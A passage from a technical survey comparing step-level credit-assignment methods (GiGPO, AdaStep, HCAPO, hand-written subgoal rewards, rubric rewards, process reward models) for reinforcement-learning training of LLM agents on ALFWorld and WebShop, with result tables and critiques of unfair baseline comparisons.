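| Attempt | Action at countertop 3 | Return | Step part | Attempt part | Total |
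|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | take potato 1 | 0.81 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| 2, first visit | go to fridge 1 | 0.74 | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| 2, second visit | take potato 1 | 0.81 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| 3 | go to cabinet 7 | 0.00 | −0.59 | −0.67 | −1.26 |

The steps are ranked correctly without a learned model. But the trip to the fridge still gets almost as much credit as taking the potato, because it was part of a successful attempt and another attempt in the group failed.

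Feng and colleagues trained agents without expert data and averaged their success rates over three random seeds:

| Base model | Training | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | PPO | 54.4% | 51.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GRPO | 72.8% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GiGPO | 86.7% | 65.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GiGPO without dividing | 86.1% | 67.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | PPO | 80.4% | 68.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GRPO | 77.6% | 66.1% |
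| Qwen2.5-7B | GiGPO | 90.8% | 72.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GiGPO without dividing | 90.2% | 75.2% |

GiGPO scores about 13 points higher than GRPO on ALFWorld and 7 to 11 points higher on WebShop. Its extra arithmetic takes about half a second of a six-minute training iteration.

### When states don't recur, or match wrongly

If no state recurs, each anchor state has a single action whose return equals the average, so the step part is zero and GiGPO reduces to GRPO. This is uncommon in ALFWorld, where fewer than 35% of the states in a group occurred only once. It is more likely where the wording of observations varies, so *STAPO* (2026) matches free-text observations by similarity instead of requiring identical text. Matching doesn't help when every attempt fails, because all the returns are zero apart from a small penalty for invalid commands.

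Matching observations can also be misleading. Two agents may arrive at the same closed microwave and read the same text, one carrying a cold potato and the other empty-handed. If the first one succeeds, its next action gets credit for the potato it was already carrying. *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2026) points out that groups can compare decisions made after different amounts of progress. HGPO, a successor to GiGPO, addresses this by also forming groups that share some of the preceding history. Longer shared histories make the comparison fairer but leave fewer actions to compare. A progress model that reads the whole history can tell the two agents apart without another attempt that has the same history.

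### Weighting step credit by its reliability

Even a correct match can give noisy credit, because the return also depends on what the agent does later. *AdaStep* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from WebShop in which two agents select the requested flavour of meat snack on the same product page. The first completes the purchase in 8 steps, while the second takes a detour and needs 23. GiGPO gives the same correct click an advantage of 3.33 for the first agent and −1.51 for the second.

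AdaStep replaces the fixed ω with a separate weight for each anchor state s:

w(s) = (variance of the average return between actions) / (total variance of the returns)

The weight is 1 if the choice of action explains all the variation in returns and 0 if it explains none. In the example, the two advantages become 1.07 and 0.35, which implies a weight of about 0.15. Both are now positive, mostly because both attempts succeeded. A useless action can keep its credit for the same reason. In another of the paper's examples, an agent that has to cool a pot washes it first, and the washing still gets 0.86.

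Estimating the weight requires at least two different actions at the anchor state, each with at least two returns. The countertop example doesn't meet this requirement because only one agent went to the fridge and only one to the cabinet. In such cases AdaStep uses a weight of 1, as GiGPO does. On WebShop, AdaStep succeeded in 82.4% of tasks with this default, but in only 77.0%, slightly below GiGPO's 77.6%, when the default was the average of the estimated weights. The estimates are biased upwards in small groups. With two actions of equal value and two differing returns for each, the estimated weight averages 1/3 instead of 0.

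With Qwen2.5-7B, AdaStep raised GiGPO's success rate on ALFWorld from 92.7% to 97.7% in familiar rooms and from 89.1% to 93.3% in unseen ones. Wang and colleagues ran both methods themselves, and AdaStep did better on average with all three base models they tried. With the smallest, Qwen3-1.7B, GiGPO did no better than GRPO on ALFWorld, and AdaStep added only about two points.

### How much of the gain comes from hindsight

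The method of Tan and colleagues, HCAPO, can distinguish steps even when no state recurs. It multiplies the discounted return by ρ, the ratio of an action's hindsight probability to the attempt's average:

Q_t = ρ_t γ^(T−t) R

The ratio varies little in practice. Tan and colleagues take the fifth root of the probabilities, which turns 0.60 into 0.90 and 0.95 into 0.99, and then limit the ratio to between 0.8 and 1.2. The discount varies much more, rising from 0.49 at the first action of a 15-step success to 1 at the last, so most of the difference between steps comes from their distance to the end.

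The ablation can't separate the effect of the discount from that of the ratio ρ, because the step-level term contains both. Increasing the term's weight from 0 to 1 raised ALFWorld success from 72.8% to 87.0% with the 1.5-billion-parameter model. A run with ρ fixed at 1 would show what hindsight adds.

An optional smoothing step, which averages each score with the next one, raised the 7-billion-parameter agent from 91.4% to 96.9% but added only 0.2 points for the smaller agent. On WebShop, HCAPO beats the weaker version of GiGPO by one point. The comparison leaves out the stronger version, which scored 75.2%, higher than HCAPO.

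### Hand-written subgoal rewards

A developer who knows the environment can write down what counts as progress. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From History to State*, do this with a tracker, a program that follows the agent's commands and observations and records, for example, whether the agent is holding the target object. The agent reads a short summary of these records instead of its full history, and the same records determine its rewards:

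| | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Success | +3.0 | +3.0 for a purchase with a full score |
| Progress | +1.0 for advancing the subgoal; +0.5 for a correct placement; +0.2 for reaching the destination; +0.2 for opening it; +0.05 for opening a new container that the tracker suggests; +0.02 for visiting a new type of location that it suggests | +0.15 for selecting a required option; +0.10 for moving on to the purchase with all of them selected |
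| Errors | −0.3 for an invalid command, for going to the wrong destination or for a late setback; −0.2 for a command with no effect, for repeated lack of progress or for looking around when it is time to place the object; −0.15 for wandering after the search; −0.1 for revisiting a location or reopening a searched container | −0.25 for buying before selecting all required options; −0.10 for a wrong option or for going back and forth between two actions; −0.08 for returning to a product or to one of its detail pages |
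| Every step | −0.01 | −0.01 |

These rules work in several cases where interpolated labels fail. The agent gets a small reward for searching a new cabinet and a small penalty for searching it again. If it finds the potato but fails the task, it keeps the reward for finding the potato.

The rules depend on knowledge of the environment. Someone has to divide each type of task into phases, parse the target and required options from the instruction, and recognise from the text when each phase is complete. GPT-5.5 drafted the rewards from a description of the task and the tracker's fields, and the researchers checked them.

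The rewards are not potential-based, so they could also reinforce loops. Arriving at the destination earns 1.2 if it also advances the subgoal. Leaving and coming back incurs about 0.57 in penalties, so if the tracker rewarded the same advance twice, the agent would gain a net 0.63 per round trip. The rules for ScienceWorld give each bonus only once, but those for ALFWorld include no stated limit. The trained agent shows no sign of looping, since it averages 16 steps per unseen game.

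With Qwen3-8B, imitating expert trajectories gave 61.7% on ALFWorld's unseen games and 62.2% on WebShop. Reinforcement learning with subgoal rewards and penalties raised these scores to 89.6% and 76.8%. When Xie and colleagues used only the final reward on WebShop, the agent still reached 72.2%, which is about 10 points of the 14.6-point gain. The remaining 4.6 points amount to 23 of 500 tasks, and each version was trained only once.

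GPT-5.4 also wrote a complete WebShop tracker with its own reward rules. Imitation worked almost as well with this tracker (61.2%), but reinforcement learning then reached only 65.8%. The generated summary was evidently good enough for imitation, so the weakness probably lies in the generated rewards, and poor reward rules may be worse than having none.

### Rubrics that a language model writes once

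*TRCA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) falls between hand-written rules and learned scores. Before training, GPT-5.6 writes 15 yes-or-no checks for each environment. Five detect new evidence, such as the target object's location, five detect useful operations, such as picking the object up, and five detect invalid actions. Ordinary code fills in the details of each task and applies the checks to every step, so training needs neither a judge nor a learned scorer.

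The step reward combines two parts:

r_t = 0.2 × (score of all checks met at this step) + 0.8 × (credit for positive checks met for the first time)

The second part of the reward is the change in a running total, so the agent can't earn it twice for the same check. The method adds these rewards to the final reward, then compares steps from similar states, as GiGPO does.

The main argument for dense progress rewards is that agents rarely succeed at first. In a sample of early attempts by Qwen2.5-1.5B, 96.5% failed, and 85.6% of the groups of attempts contained no success. Zhang and colleagues also report that 72.2% of the actions in failed attempts carried a useful signal, but this figure includes commands that were merely valid.

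Rare successes slow training but needn't prevent it. Feng and colleagues trained the same model with GRPO and raised its success rate on ALFWorld from 4.1% to 72.8%. Rubric rewards seem to speed up early training. On ALFWorld's two-object tasks, TRCA reached 69.2% after 3,840 attempts, while GRPO reached 46.7% after 6,400. After full training with Qwen2.5-7B, TRCA reached 94.5% on ALFWorld and 83.8% on WebShop. GraphGPO, which joins a group's attempts into one graph of states and assigns credit by their relation to success, reached 93.3% and 80.3% without rubrics.

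### Current success rates side by side

The first five rows below show agents without a learned progress model, and the last four show agents that use learned step scores or ratings. A dash marks a missing figure. Step limits are listed for ALFWorld first, then WebShop.

| Method | Base model | Data before reinforcement learning | Attempts in training | Step limits | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
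| GiGPO without dividing | Qwen2.5-7B | none | 19,200 | 50, 15 | 90.2% | 75.2% |
| AdaStep | Qwen2.5-7B | none | about 19,200 | 50, 30 | 97.7%; unseen 93.3% | 82.4% |
| HCAPO | Qwen2.5-7B | none | 19,200 | 50, 15 | 91.4%; smoothed 96.9% | 73.8% |
| TRCA | Qwen2.5-7B | none | – | – | 94.5% | 83.8% |
| Subgoal rewards | Qwen3-8B | 2,628 and 1,571 expert trajectories | 4,000 and 800 | 30, 15 | 83.6%; unseen 89.6% | 76.8% |
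| Choudhury's AgentPRM | Llama 3.2 3B | supervised examples | 70,000 | – | unseen 88.1% | – |
| Xi et al.'s AgentPRM, 8×8 search | Qwen2.5-3B | expert attempts | 16 per task | –, 6 | – | 76.0% |
| SPA-RL | Llama 3.2 3B | expert trajectories | 28,510 on ALFWorld for the scorer | – | unseen 79.1% | 64.1% |
| RePro | Qwen2.5-7B | rated successes of GiGPO agents | – | – | 97.5% | 80.5% |

Most comparisons between rows are unfair because the agents differ in size and prior training, and the ALFWorld figures mix results from familiar and unseen rooms. AdaStep's comparison lists Feng and colleagues' prompting results under familiar rooms, so their 90.2% for GiGPO probably belongs there too. Their prompt also lists every command available at each step, whereas the agent trained on subgoal rewards must write commands without such a list.

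Baseline comparisons can be misleading even within one paper. AdaStep allows 30 steps on WebShop, but its PPO and GRPO figures there for the 7-billion-parameter model are identical to those Feng and colleagues obtained with 15 steps. Wang and colleagues reran GiGPO, so only that comparison is fair. TRCA's GiGPO figures match the original ones, but its GRPO result on WebShop is 75.0% instead of 66.1%, which puts GRPO ahead of GiGPO. The nine-point difference between the two GRPO results is about as large as the gain GiGPO originally reported.

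A few experiments come closer to comparing a learned scorer with its rivals in the same set-up. In Feng and colleagues' tests on ALFWorld with the 7-billion-parameter model, PPO, whose critic is a learned step scorer, scored about 10 points lower than GiGPO. But PPO's results with models of this size range from 43.2% in AdaStep's comparison to 91.2% in *AttnSR*, so a poorly tuned critic could explain the gap. In SPA-RL's ablation, learned progress scores did no better than a simple reward for executable commands.

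The best evidence for learning a progress model is that RePro scored 5 to 6 points higher than GiGPO on WebShop after the same warm-up. With the larger model on ALFWorld, however, a simple format penalty did as well as RePro.

An agent can do well on ALFWorld without a learned progress model. GiGPO brought a 1.5-billion-parameter model to 86.7% success without demonstrations. Choudhury's AgentPRM reached 88.1% with a model twice the size and more than three times as many attempts, though GiGPO was probably tested in easier rooms. ALFWorld is also becoming too easy to separate the methods. GLM-5.2, a large model that Wang and colleagues only prompted, succeeded in 95.1% of unseen games. On WebShop it reached only 23.5%, far below the trained 7-billion-parameter agents.

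### What grouped attempts can't supply

GiGPO can compute step scores only after the whole group has finished, because each score is the difference between one recorded return and the average of others. It therefore has no score for an agent halfway through a single attempt, and it can't be used to detect that the attempt is failing or to choose among candidate commands. A PRM such as Choudhury's can be used to choose among commands.

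The trained policy does contain some of this information. Oh and colleagues' progress advantage recovers it by comparing the policy with the model from before training, which requires keeping both models.

Hand-written trackers and rubrics can score an unfinished attempt, and they work for any agent whose commands they can parse. But they can rate a command only after the environment has responded to it, and each new environment needs new rules.

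Each new policy also needs new group comparisons, which require several attempts from the same starting point. This is easy to arrange in a simulator but not in a live online shop. A learned scorer can be reused with other agents, at least to choose among finished attempts, as Xia and colleagues' reward model was.
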